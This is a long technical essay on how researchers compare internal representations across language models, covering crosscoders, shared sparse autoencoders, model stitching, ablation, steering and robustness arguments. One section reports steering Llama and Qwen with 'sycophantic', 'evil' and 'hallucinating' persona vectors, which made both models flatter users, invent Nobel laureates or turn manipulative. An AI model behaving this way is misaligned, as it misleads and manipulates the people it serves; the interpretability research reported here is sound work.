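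Neither check limits what the map can do. A rotation preserves all distances, so if a rotation is enough to align two models, they have the same geometry. A general linear map can also stretch some directions and flatten others, so its success is weaker evidence. A neural network used as a map can produce much of the agreement itself. For example, most layers of a language model encode which token the model has just read. A flexible map could identify the token from model A's representation and then output the vector that model B usually has for that token. It would predict part of B's activity on held-out documents even if the models had nothing in common except having received the same token.

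Researchers can measure how much agreement comes from the shared input by predicting model B's representations from the token alone, or from an untrained copy of model A. Only the improvement over these baselines is evidence of something the models learned.

### What a successful map still proves

If a linear map scores well on new documents and clearly beats those baselines, much of the variation in model B's layer can be computed from weighted sums of A's activations. A linear probe that works on the part of B's activations that the map predicts will also work on A's activations after the map is applied to them. This is a substantial finding about two separately trained models, but it doesn't establish that they share features, for several reasons.

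- **The relation may hold in one direction only.** Suppose model A distinguishes beagles from poodles and model B treats both as "dog". A map from A to B can be perfect, while no map from B to A can recover the breeds. Researchers should therefore fit both.
- **The features may not correspond.** The map carries the whole of A's space into B's. It can succeed even if A's features land between B's features, as in the example of the two sets of calendar features on one circle.
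- **Rare features hardly count.** Take a feature that is active on one token in a thousand, with a squared strength equal to the layer's total variance. It accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation. A map could lose it completely and R² would fall from, say, 0.950 to 0.949.
- **In the last layer, a good map may be unsurprising.** Nearly equal token scores already force a near-linear match there.

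### Translating without pairs

Some methods for comparing embedding models learn to map between A's vectors and B's without knowing which belong together. They use A's vectors for one set of texts and B's vectors for a different set. Training adjusts two maps, one in each direction, until the translated vectors have the same distribution as the target model's own vectors and translating a vector there and back returns the original.

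An alignment method that never sees paired texts cannot memorise pairs. If it matches new texts to their correct counterparts, the two models' sets of vectors must have very similar and fairly irregular shapes. Such a match is better evidence of convergence than an equally accurate map learned from pairs.

Meeting the training criteria does not show that the matching is correct. Suppose four words sit at the corners of a square in each model. There are eight ways to lay one square on the other, and all satisfy both criteria. A map that turns cats into dogs passes the round-trip test if the return map turns dogs back into cats. Researchers need known pairs only to test which matching they have found. If they also use those pairs to choose the best of several trained maps, the pairs have helped to produce the result.

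### Crosscoders

A learned map relates whole spaces, not individual features. To get features, researchers can train a single dictionary on several models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder for this purpose. In slightly simplified notation, a crosscoder for two models is

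f = S(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + c)

x̂_A = D_A f + b_A

x̂_B = D_B f + b_B

The encoders E_A and E_B combine both models' representations into one list of feature strengths, f, which the function S keeps sparse. The decoders D_A and D_B then rebuild each model's representation from f. Each feature therefore has one strength but two directions. For feature 17, these are column 17 of D_A and column 17 of D_B. The models can have layers of different widths, and their features don't need a separate pairing step.

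In the original version, S only removes negative values, and training minimises

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ × Σ f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

where d_i^A and d_i^B are feature i's directions in the two models. The last term is an L1 penalty, which charges each feature for its strength multiplied by the lengths of its two directions. Many newer crosscoders replace the penalty with a fixed budget of active features, using a method called BatchTopK that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text.

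A crosscoder also needs both models' representations of the same text, even if their tokenizers differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solved this by extending a window in each model's tokens until the text in the two windows matched. If one tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", they pair the first model's representation of "1989" with the second model's representation of "9", since both models have processed the whole year by then. The procedure aligned more than 99% of sample texts for each pair of models they tested.

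A feature's strength cannot reveal whether both models have it, because the crosscoder computes only one strength for both. Correlating the feature's activity across the models would always give 1. Researchers look at the lengths of the directions instead:

r_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

Researchers call a feature shared when its value is near 0.5, which means it helps reconstruct both models' activations. A value near 1 means only model A uses the feature, and a value near 0 means only model B does.

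### Why joint training favours shared features

Suppose two concepts are equally common and equally strong, but one is present in both models and the other only in A. Giving the shared concept a dictionary entry reduces the crosscoder's error in both reconstructions, so the total reduction is twice as large. When the dictionary is too small for everything, a concept found in only one model therefore has to explain about twice as much of that model's variation as a shared concept explains in each model to be included. BatchTopK has a similar effect on each token. It usually ranks features by strength times the summed lengths of their directions, so a shared feature with two directions of length 1 ranks above an exclusive feature with one direction of length 1 unless the exclusive feature is at least twice as strong.

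Joint training can also merge features that are merely similar. For example, the legal-dispute feature described earlier might have strength 1 on divorce cases and 0.5 on fraud cases in model A, and the reverse in model B. If both kinds of case are rare and equally common, two separate dictionaries would contain features with a correlation of about 0.8. A crosscoder can replace them with one feature of strength 0.75 on every legal dispute, which captures 90% of the squared activity in each model and frees a dictionary entry for something else. This single shared feature gives no sign that the two models emphasise different cases.

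*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) argues that this bias explains why crosscoders struggle to find small changes in a model after further training on a narrow topic. The changed features are rare and weak, so they contribute little to the reconstruction error, and common shared features take up the available entries. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken et al.) found that the features crosscoders label as exclusive to one model tend to be active on many tokens and to mix unrelated meanings. That is roughly what one would expect if too few entries had to cover everything the models don't share.

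In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models separately on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was an ordinary transformer and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared although their directions in the two models were almost at right angles. The researchers concluded that the method overestimates shared structure when the models differ substantially.

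They may be right, but the angles are weak evidence, because separately trained models can differ by just a rotation, like the two imaginary models in the cat, dog and car example.

The result also depended heavily on one setting, which is a better reason for doubt. Chaudhari and colleagues then tried a variant that reserves some features as shared, forces them to have the same direction in both models and penalises them less than the others. Earlier work recommended a penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one, but they had to raise it to about 0.7 times to separate shared from model-specific features well. In their final count, 18,940 of 23,076 features (82%) were shared. It is hard to tell how much of that figure reflects the models and how much reflects the choice of penalty.

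### A test with known answers

To measure the bias directly, Jiralerspong and Bricken built artificial data from 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Two simulated models shared most of the concepts, and each had 2.5% to itself, for a total of 102 exclusive concepts. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to all of model B's directions. Each representation was the sum of a few active concepts plus a little noise. They trained crosscoders on 800 million pairs of these representations, and counted a concept as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

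Every type of crosscoder the researchers tested learned concepts exclusive to one model later in training than concepts shared by both. The researchers assigned frequencies to concepts at random, so exclusive concepts were not systematically rarer, and the delay must come mainly from the joint training. A crosscoder that stops training early, or whose dictionary is too small, will miss more of the differences between two models than of their similarities.

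Their remedy, the dedicated feature crosscoder, divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It reconstructs each model's activations using only that model's features and the shared ones. An A-only feature receives no training signal from the reconstruction error in model B, so training does not push it to become shared.

On the artificial data, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. This was especially true when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which the researchers think is the realistic case. The design also usually produced more false positives, which were "exclusive" features that really represented shared concepts or matched no concept.

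Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. Someone judging whether models converge has no such reason to prefer one error over the other. Another drawback for that purpose is that the researchers choose the number of exclusive features themselves. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they reserved 5% of 131,072 features for each model, so the remaining 90% is not evidence that the models share 90% of their features.

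No one knows in advance which features are exclusive to a real model, so the researchers checked the exclusive features with a linear map trained separately from the crosscoder. The map carried each feature's direction into the other model, and an AI judge rated whether it had the same effect there. The dedicated features looked more exclusive on this test than the most lopsided features of a standard crosscoder. However, a map trained to reduce squared error neglects rare features, so a rare feature could look exclusive even though both models have it. The researchers describe their score as a proxy, and by "exclusive" they mean only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart, so it may still represent the concept in another way.

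### When shared features look exclusive

The L1 penalty can cause the opposite error. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B with the chat version developed from it. They found two ways a crosscoder with this penalty can label a feature "chat-only" when both versions have it.

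The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it is active, its true direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the basic model, and λ is 0.4. For a true length a, the learned length w minimises (a − w)² + 0.4w. This gives 0.8 in the chat model, which is slightly too short. It gives 0 in the basic model, because dropping the direction lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. The feature then appears to exist only in the chat model, and its contribution to the basic model becomes part of the reconstruction error.

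The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses other features to reconstruct the same content in the basic model. In the simplest case, it learns two copies of a shared feature, one for each model. With directions of length 1, the penalty is f × (1 + 1) for a single shared feature of strength f and f × 1 + f × 1 for two exclusive copies. These are equal, so training does not favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one per model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

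A test called latent scaling checks whether a chat-only feature is specific to the chat model. It finds the multiple of the feature's direction that best explains the base model's representations, then divides it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Calculating the ratio on the reconstruction error detects shrinkage, and calculating it on the reconstruction detects decoupling. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed the test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

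BatchTopK avoids decoupling because two copies of a feature use two places in the budget, while a shared feature uses only one. The same budget limit also works against truly exclusive features. A researcher who changes the sparsity method to remove false differences may therefore lose some real ones, so it's worth reporting the results of both methods.

Latent scaling also does not carry over directly to separately trained models. It looks for the chat model's direction inside the base model, which makes sense only because the chat model was fine-tuned from the base model and the two have nearly the same coordinates. For unrelated models, researchers could instead test on new text whether the feature's activity predicts activity along any direction in the other model's representations.

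### One dictionary for many models

Some recent methods train one dictionary or one common space for several models. If they work, they are useful because a researcher could label features once and reuse the labels across models. Whether their results are evidence of shared concepts depends on what the training forced the models to agree on.

Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) introduced universal SAEs for vision models. For each batch of images, one randomly chosen model is used to compute the feature strengths, and every model's activations must be reconstructed from them. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 17, for example, is meant to represent the same thing in all four. The four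 models jointly determine which features are active in half of the training steps, and one model determines this for all of them in the other half. Training also requires the feature strengths computed from each model to reconstruct the activations of the other three.

The training therefore pushes the models to agree on which features are active and how strongly. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of their agreement scores may come directly from this, and they ran a control in which each model selects its features separately. The control shows that much of the apparent agreement for SPARC, an earlier method, came from joint selection. When the models selected features jointly, SPARC's feature strengths correlated across models better than SharedSAE's. When each model selected its own, SharedSAE did better, and the share of variation that SPARC explained in Gemma fell from 0.63 to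 0.25.

SharedSAE explained 0.80 of the variation with each model alone, compared with 0.83 for four separate SAEs, so one set of features describes the four models nearly as well as four separate sets. Its feature strengths also had 1.8 times the correlation across models of those from separate SAEs that the researchers matched afterwards. This higher correlation is weaker evidence of shared representations than it seems, because a method trained for agreement should beat separate SAEs on this measure whether or not the models have more in common than researchers thought.

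In another test, the researchers rebuilt each model from the strengths computed by a different one. Llama scored 0.74 from Qwen's strengths and 0.79 from its own. These scores appear to come from the joint vote. If so, Llama helped determine which features were active, and some information about Llama could have reached the reconstruction. Repeating the test using only Qwen to select the active features would remove this problem.

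Ognev and colleagues froze the trained dictionary and attached new models, training only an encoder and decoder for each. The new models' reconstructions were nearly as good as those from SAEs of their own. This is better evidence because the new models had no influence on the features, but it still needs a comparison with an untrained network.

### Choosing models that will agree

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect models through a common space without a dictionary of features. Each model has one linear adapter that maps its representations into the space and another that maps them back, and all models share two small networks between the adapters. Training rewards reconstructing a model's representation of a text, both from its own position in the space and from the position of another model's representation, and placing different models' representations of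 the same text close together.

The researchers tested the result on documents kept out of training. Given one model's vector for a text, they could find another model's vector for the same text among 3,600 candidates more than 99% of the time, which rules out memorising. But passages from different documents are mostly easy to tell apart, much as in the small galleries that Koepke and colleagues criticised. When the 3,600 texts came from nine themes, such as mathematics and toxic language, many candidates were similar and the rate was 61% to 79%.

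Retrieval was almost as accurate when each of the five models in turn was added to a space trained on the other four. A linear probe that recognised the nine themes in four models worked nearly as well on the fifth, though the drop was larger for biased text.

However, the researchers had chosen the five models by fitting a linear map from each candidate to a Llama model and keeping only those for which the map found the right text among 4,096 more than half the time. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and the others at most 5%.

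Kim and colleagues say openly that they are studying compatible models, which is reasonable for building a tool. But the rejected models are at least as important as the accepted ones for judging convergence. Not all of the separately trained language models were close to linear transformations of one another, at least at the layers tested, and a reader who saw only the five successes would think they were. Even 5% is far above the 0.02% expected by chance, so the rejected models may still have had something in common with Llama.

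### Shared by design

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) studies three image models, so its results are not direct evidence about language models. It learns one dictionary shared by all three models and a private dictionary for each. The shared dictionary alone explained 0.54 of the variation on average, and all the dictionaries together explained 0.60, which looks like strong evidence that most of the structure is common to the models.

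The training loss encourages that outcome. One term penalises whatever the shared dictionary fails to reconstruct by itself, which discourages reliance on the private dictionaries. Another rewards similar activation strengths for the same shared features across models. Weighting these terms differently would probably change the split between shared and private features. The dictionaries also leave 40% of the variation unexplained, and that remainder could easily contain model-specific structure.

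Zhu and Luo report that their method is up to a hundred times as successful at finding the same image across models as methods without a unified dictionary. Methods without common coordinates should perform near chance on this task no matter how similar the models are, so the comparison mainly confirms that the new method has common coordinates.

The test on CLIP, an image model not used to train the shared dictionary, is more informative, and the dictionary explained about half of CLIP's variation. But a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions can reconstruct much of almost any vector. In two dimensions, the best of twelve evenly spaced directions always recovers at least 93% of a vector's squared length. Coverage is much worse in hundreds of dimensions, and comparing the result with that of a random dictionary of the same size would show how much of the score comes from coverage.

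### Controls and the errors they detect

A study that claims to have found shared features should include controls for the errors its method can make, but it does not need every control in the table.

| Control | Error it detects |
|---|---|
| Score a learned map on documents not used to fit it | The map has fitted noise or memorised passages |
| Shuffle the pairs and fit again | The method scores well even when the pairs mean nothing |
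| Try a rotation as well as a general linear map or a network | The flexibility of the map produces the match |
| Predict model B from the token alone, or from an untrained copy of model A | The text produces the match, not anything the models learned |
| Fit maps in both directions | One model contains the other's information but lacks an equivalent structure |
| Report the models that failed a screening test | Choosing compatible models produces the convergence |
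| Let each model choose its features alone | A joint vote forces the models to agree |
| Add a known, artificial feature to one model's representations and look for it afterwards | Joint training misses or merges real differences |
| Test "exclusive" features against the other model's representations | A sparsity penalty has hidden a shared feature |
| Vary the penalty and the number of reserved features | The proportion of shared features reflects the settings |
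| Attach a new model to the frozen dictionary, and compare with a random dictionary of the same size | The features fit only the models in training, or any dictionary would do |
| Repeat the training with other seeds | The feature is an accident of one run |

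## Testing whether a shared feature does the same work in each model

A match between two features can pass all these controls and still be only a correlation, because almost all of them compare what the features respond to or how well one model's activity predicts another's. Features that are active on the same text may affect their models' output differently. Suppose two models each have a feature that is active inside quotations. In model A, later layers use the feature to predict the closing quotation mark. In model B, later layers don't use it and rely instead on another signal that also marks quotations. The two features could have a correlation of 1 on any text, but deleting the one in model A would cause the model to leave its quotations unclosed, while deleting the one in model B would have no effect.

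Real models contain features like the one in model B. Jiralerspong and Bricken found features whose strongest examples had an obvious theme, such as the Falun Gong movement in Qwen and conflicts involving Native Americans in Llama. But changing these features had no consistent effect on the models' replies. They suspect that such features only accompany others that do affect the replies.

### Deleting a feature and adding its direction

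To find out what a feature does, researchers change it while the model runs and watch the output. If x is the model's representation, d the feature's direction and f its strength on the current token, the two usual changes are

deletion (ablation): x′ = x − f × d

addition (steering): x′ = x + α × s × d

Here s is the greatest strength the feature reached in a large sample of text, and α scales the amount added, so α = 1 adds the feature at that strength. Deleting a single neuron means setting its output to zero.

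Researchers usually measure the effect of a deletion by the rise in the model's loss or by the KL divergence between its predictions before and after. The loss depends only on the probability of the word that actually came next, while the KL divergence depends on the probabilities of all the words. Suppose a model gives "Paris" 50%, "London" 40% and "cheese" 10%, and a deletion swaps the last two figures. If the next word is "Paris", the loss does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

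Deletion and steering can both give misleading results. Deleting a feature may have no effect even if the model normally relies on it, because another component takes over its function. Strong steering can push a model into states it never reaches by itself, and its text then tends to become repetitive.

### Deleting the universal neurons of GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) deleted the neurons that separately trained models share, which they call universal neurons. They identified these neurons at three points in training in five GPT-2 Small models with different seeds, using 5 million tokens and a method much like that of Gurnee and colleagues. About 4.7% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training, and 5.7% were at three quarters.

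They then set all the universal neurons to zero, which raised the loss and shifted the predictions substantially. Zeroing all the other neurons instead, about 94% of the total, had a minimal effect. The model was by far the most sensitive to deletions in the first layer. Neurons there combine little information from different words, so the shared neurons that matter most may be those that represent surface features of the text.

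If the comparison is right, a small language model could lose nearly all of these neurons and still predict text almost as well. This is surprising, and other researchers should reproduce it before anyone relies on it.

Nandan and colleagues also checked whether universal neurons stay universal during training. More than 80% of those identified at one checkpoint still qualified at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% did. If neurons qualified at random, about 5% would. But some persistence is expected, because the later checkpoint is the same network after more training.

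The researchers measured the combined effect of deleting a whole set of universal neurons, so their results show that the set is important in each model, but not that a neuron in one model does the same job as its partner in another. Researchers could test this by deleting a neuron and its partner separately and checking whether the same next words become more or less likely. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a universal neuron that lowers the probability of years. If its partners do the same job, deleting any of them should make years more likely.

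### Steering Qwen with directions from Llama

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether a direction that changes one model's behaviour has the same effect in another. They used their crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They began with three directions in Llama, called persona vectors, which make it "sycophantic" (eager to agree and flatter), "evil" or "hallucinating" (inclined to make things up). They had found these without the crosscoder, by a method that other researchers had developed. Translating one into Qwen took four steps:

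1. Find the ten shared features whose Llama directions have the highest cosine similarity to the persona vector.
2. Look up the same ten features' directions in Qwen.
3. Average those, giving each a weight equal to its cosine similarity from step 1.
4. Rescale the result to the length of the original vector.

Judging by the researchers' side-by-side sample replies, all three transfers worked. With the sycophantic vector, both models flattered the user and agreed excessively. With the hallucinating vector, both invented plausible Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama's replies dark and nihilistic but Qwen's manipulative and predatory, so the two models were less alike in that case.

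The crosscoder learned only to reconstruct activations, without information about behaviour, so the successful transfers are independent evidence that its paired directions correspond. Its training did not use the persona vectors either. The closest Llama feature had a cosine similarity of 0.38 to the sycophantic vector, 0.35 to the evil one and 0.26 to the hallucinating one. These similarities are well above chance, since the best of 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would reach only about 0.07. But even a feature with a similarity of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the vector's squared length.

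The ten features also do not always match the name of the trait. Those for the evil vector mostly do: the first is active on torture and sadism, and the second on manipulation and exploitation. But the list for the hallucinating vector begins with formal professional writing, corporate or legal language, numbered lists, and colons used as separators. Steering towards that style might be enough to make a small model fill a list of prize winners with invented names, even if Qwen has no direction for making things up. Steering Qwen with ten other shared features, combined in the same way, would show how much the effect depends on the choice of features.

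The transfers are therefore fairly good evidence that the crosscoder maps features correctly between the models, but weaker evidence that flattery is a natural concept. They show that Qwen has a direction that produces flattery and that the crosscoder can find it from Llama's. Both models learned from human writing and were then trained as assistants, which are two obvious explanations for why they both have such a direction.

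Their other test moved single features between the models with a separate linear map, and used a score instead of sample replies. They steered both models at eleven strengths while asking open questions such as "What's on your mind?", and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rate from 1 to 5 how similar the effects were. They checked 25 ratings by hand.

The judge had instructions to ignore incoherence and consider only the direction of the change, so its scores need careful reading. A feature for floating islands scored 1 because Llama wrote about an island resort while Qwen repeated phrases about "the user". A feature labelled as legal language about time limits and problems scored 5, although at the highest strength shown Qwen mostly repeated "the problem". The judge was right that both models drifted towards the word "problem", but that does not show that they share a concept of legal deadlines.

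### Replacing a whole layer

Researchers can also replace a layer's entire output with a reconstruction from shared features. Ognev and colleagues did this with their shared dictionary for four small language models. On their scale, 0 means the loss is as high as when the layer's output is replaced with its average, and 1 means the loss does not increase. The shared dictionary scored 0.957 on average, and separate SAEs for each model scored 0.963. So the dictionary keeps nearly everything each model needs for its predictions.

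But each model has its own decoder, so the same feature could contribute differently to each model without lowering this score. An average over all text also gives little information about rare features.

### Stitching models that use different cues

Researchers can stitch the early layers of one network (the sender) to the later layers of another (the receiver). If the combined network is as accurate as the receiver was alone, many take this as a sign that the two networks have similar representations. In 2023, however, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues reported in *Model Stitching* that small image networks stitched together could be highly accurate even when the stitch ran from a late layer of the sender into a much earlier layer of the receiver. They suspected that the stitch was finding other representations that happened to give similar results.

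Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this suspicion with networks known to use different information. They took pictures of handwritten digits and gave each digit its own background colour, so that a network could identify a digit by its shape or its colour. They trained some networks on pictures where only shape predicted the answer, and others on pictures where only colour did. When they stitched a colour network into a shape network, the combination was more accurate than the shape network alone at each of the five layers they tried.

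The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, they trained a sender on plain coloured patches and stitched it into a receiver trained only on grey digits. They used only coloured patches to train and test the stitch. The receiver alone was 99.0% accurate on its digits. With the stitch, it gave the right answer for every coloured patch, at every layer.

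They then removed the sender and made ten random vectors, one per class, adding noise to produce 6,000 samples of each. These samples also stitched successfully into a network trained on digit shapes.

Geometry explains most of this. A linear map can send ten independent vectors to any ten places, so a stitch can learn to send "red" to wherever the receiver represents zeros. The rest of the receiver then processes the result normally, even though the input contained no digit. The experiment requires only that the sender's ten classes be distinct.

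A stitch trained on correct answers can learn any such assignment. One trained to reproduce the receiver's own representations of the same inputs has much less freedom, because it would have to map a red patch to the digit network's representation of a red patch. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares the two approaches and favours direct matching. Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted their linear map this way, so their transfers are less open to the objection.

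*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) confirms that stitches trained on answers cannot reliably distinguish models that use different cues, and traces the problem to what each model ignores. For example, a network that relies on colour treats a red 3 and a red 7 alike, while one that relies on shape does not. The paper proposes a test that works in both directions to detect such differences.

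All these experiments used image networks, most of them with few classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens in widely varied contexts, so a stitching layer has far fewer ways to succeed by relabelling. But that risk returns when researchers test a translated feature on only a few behaviours.

### The same picture from differently organised networks

Two networks can behave identically on every possible input and still be organised differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check this completely in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Each network takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a single picture. Each internal neuron's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, and the researchers could look at every one.

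Researchers took networks from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. One of these networks draws a skull. The researchers then trained another network to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights also used to train language models.

The outputs were the same, but the internal pictures differed radically. The evolved network had close to one component for each regularity. The trained network split a single regularity among disconnected parts and mixed parts that should have been independent, a pattern Kumar and colleagues call fractured and entangled.

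Two networks can draw the same symmetric face in different ways. One might use a neuron that computes a bell curve of the horizontal position. The curve has the same value at matching points on the left and right, so the network can draw both halves of the face from it. The other might draw each half separately. Deleting the neuron would damage both halves equally, while deleting a component of the second network might damage only one. Deleting components can therefore distinguish the networks even though their finished pictures are the same.

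If language models are fractured in this way, two of them could both do arithmetic perfectly while one uses a single mechanism for addition and the other uses several, each in different contexts. A matched feature might then correspond to only one of the second model's mechanisms, and a test on one kind of text would miss the others. Kumar and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. Their evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture, and they do not claim that gradient descent always produces fractured representations. The difference between evolution and gradient descent is also larger than any difference between two language models, which are all trained by gradient descent.

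### Similar representations, different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for cases where language models represent a problem similarly but handle it differently. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 assistant models from eight families. For each of the 91 pairs of models, they compared representations of the problem's last token. They later added two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

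The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models got wrong. CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 hardest problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 easiest, which at least ten solved. Under Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, we would expect the reverse, since strong agreement should come from representing the world correctly. The pattern was clear in science and misconceptions, negligible in common sense (a difference of 0.007) and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

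The CKA values mean little because the researchers used the ordinary version, which would give unrelated models a score of about 0.95 with 201 inputs and 4,096 isotropic dimensions. The chance level is lower for real layers, but these figures don't show how much lower. Shared neighbours are a safer guide. With five neighbours per problem, models shared 64.5% on hard problems and 58.4% on easy ones, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance, so both the similarity and the small difference between hard and easy problems are probably real.

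Usama and Chang also compared 14 untrained networks and found them more alike than the trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612 and neighbour overlap of 59% against 44%. They conclude that models start out similar and diverge during training. At the least, a good deal of similarity between language models can arise without training.

Next, they divided each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models represent the input similarly but reason differently. The drop could also come from the models' different vocabularies, because late layers prepare a choice among a model's own tokens. CKA also falls when one representation is stretched in some directions relative to another, even if the stretch has no effect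 on the output. They did not compare the steps the models took to reach their answers.

In the last experiment, a probe trained to predict one model's correct answers predicted another model's with 66% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome would give 62.9%, so the models share only a little of this information. Deleting the directions that the probe used changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, which would be about one answer out of 70 if every model was tested. On the 224 easiest problems, it changed 5.5%.

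The experiment supports a narrower claim than Usama and Chang's conclusion that the models encode this information without using it. A probe for correctness probably detects how hard a problem is, and a model can give the same answer without representing that difficulty. Deleting directions that represent the content of the problem might have a much larger effect. Removing a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, changed up to 63% of answers in one model, although the researchers note that this reflects the head's general importance.

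### What a pass and a fail license

The most convincing evidence would combine deletion and steering. Deleting a feature from one model and its partner from the other would make the same words less likely in the same contexts, and adding either feature would make those words more likely. Mismatched pairs of similar strength would not show this pattern. This result would justify the claim that the two models have corresponding features with the same function, at least on the kinds of text tested. None of the studies above ran the full test.

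A feature that passes this test may still not be a natural concept. The feature for "pone" in citation codes would probably pass, since deleting it from either of the two small models that Bricken and colleagues studied should make the rest of a citation code harder to predict. For Lewis, a property is natural partly because of what it can cause in the world, but an intervention measures only what a feature causes inside a model. Passing does rule out that the match is a by-product neither model uses.

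A failed test has many more possible explanations than a passed one. The second model may lack the concept, represent it at another layer, spread it over several features, or have a backup that hides the effect of deleting the feature. The map between the models may have lost a rare feature, or the steering may have been too weak. Steering Llama more strongly with its "American exceptionalism" feature made its answers about the United States steadily more boastful, but when Qwen was steered with the same feature, its answers got the lowest possible score at every strength. Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude only that Qwen has no direct linear counterpart of Llama's feature, not that it lacks the concept.

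## How much weight shared features deserve over model-specific ones

Whether a feature that plays the same role in two models deserves more weight than one found in a single model depends on the question. A developer who wants to know why a model flatters its users needs the features that cause the flattery, and it makes little difference whether other models have them. For this question, a feature's weight depends on its effect in that model, which researchers can measure by deleting the feature or steering with it. Finding the feature in other models matters here only because it makes the feature less likely to be an accident of one SAE.

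Tests on a single network cannot show how much weight a feature deserves as evidence about the world, because a network can rely as heavily on a feature for a citation code as on one for an animal species. The usual evidence is agreement between models, and the reasoning behind it long predates language models.

### The argument from independent agreement

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

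1. Several separately trained models have corresponding features for some concept, such as "cat".
2. If the concept follows a real division in the world, we should expect capable models to have such features.
3. If it does not, their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence.
4. So the agreement is evidence that the concept is natural.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning robustness analysis. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, noted that every mathematical model of a population contains false simplifications. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and trusting the results they share. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to science in general, as a way of telling what is real from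 what is an artefact of one method.

The third premise requires the models to be at least partly independent. Wimsatt made partial independence a requirement of all such procedures. In *Seeing Things*, the philosopher Robert Hudson states the core argument: two processes that work differently are unlikely to produce the same artefact, so if they give the same report, the best explanation is that both are reliable and the report is true. Hudson rejects this argument, objecting to the notion of independence.

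### When the models share an assumption

In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) uses an example from ecology to show what agreement between simplified models can and cannot establish. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the average number of prey is m/(ab) and the average number of predators is r/a, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate of capture, and b the rate at which captured prey become new predators. With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, there are 500 prey and 100 predators on average. If a farmer sprays a pesticide that harms both, lowering r to 0.8 and raising m to 0.7, the averages become 700 prey and 80 predators, so spraying has increased the pest population.

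The same model predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever, but that prediction disappears if the growth of the prey slows as they approach some limit. With a limit of 2,000, the pesticide still raises the prey from 500 to 700 and lowers the predators from 75 to 52. The result also holds in a more complicated model in which predators can eat only so much, so it evidently doesn't depend on either simplification.

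All three models assume that predators and prey control each other's numbers. In an orchard where frost determines how many insects survive, all three would be wrong, and a fourth model with the same assumption would add no evidence.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, made a more general objection. As Weisberg presents it, if we know that at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply must be true, but if we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for what they imply. This is a problem for language models, since each is an imperfect model even of its own training text.

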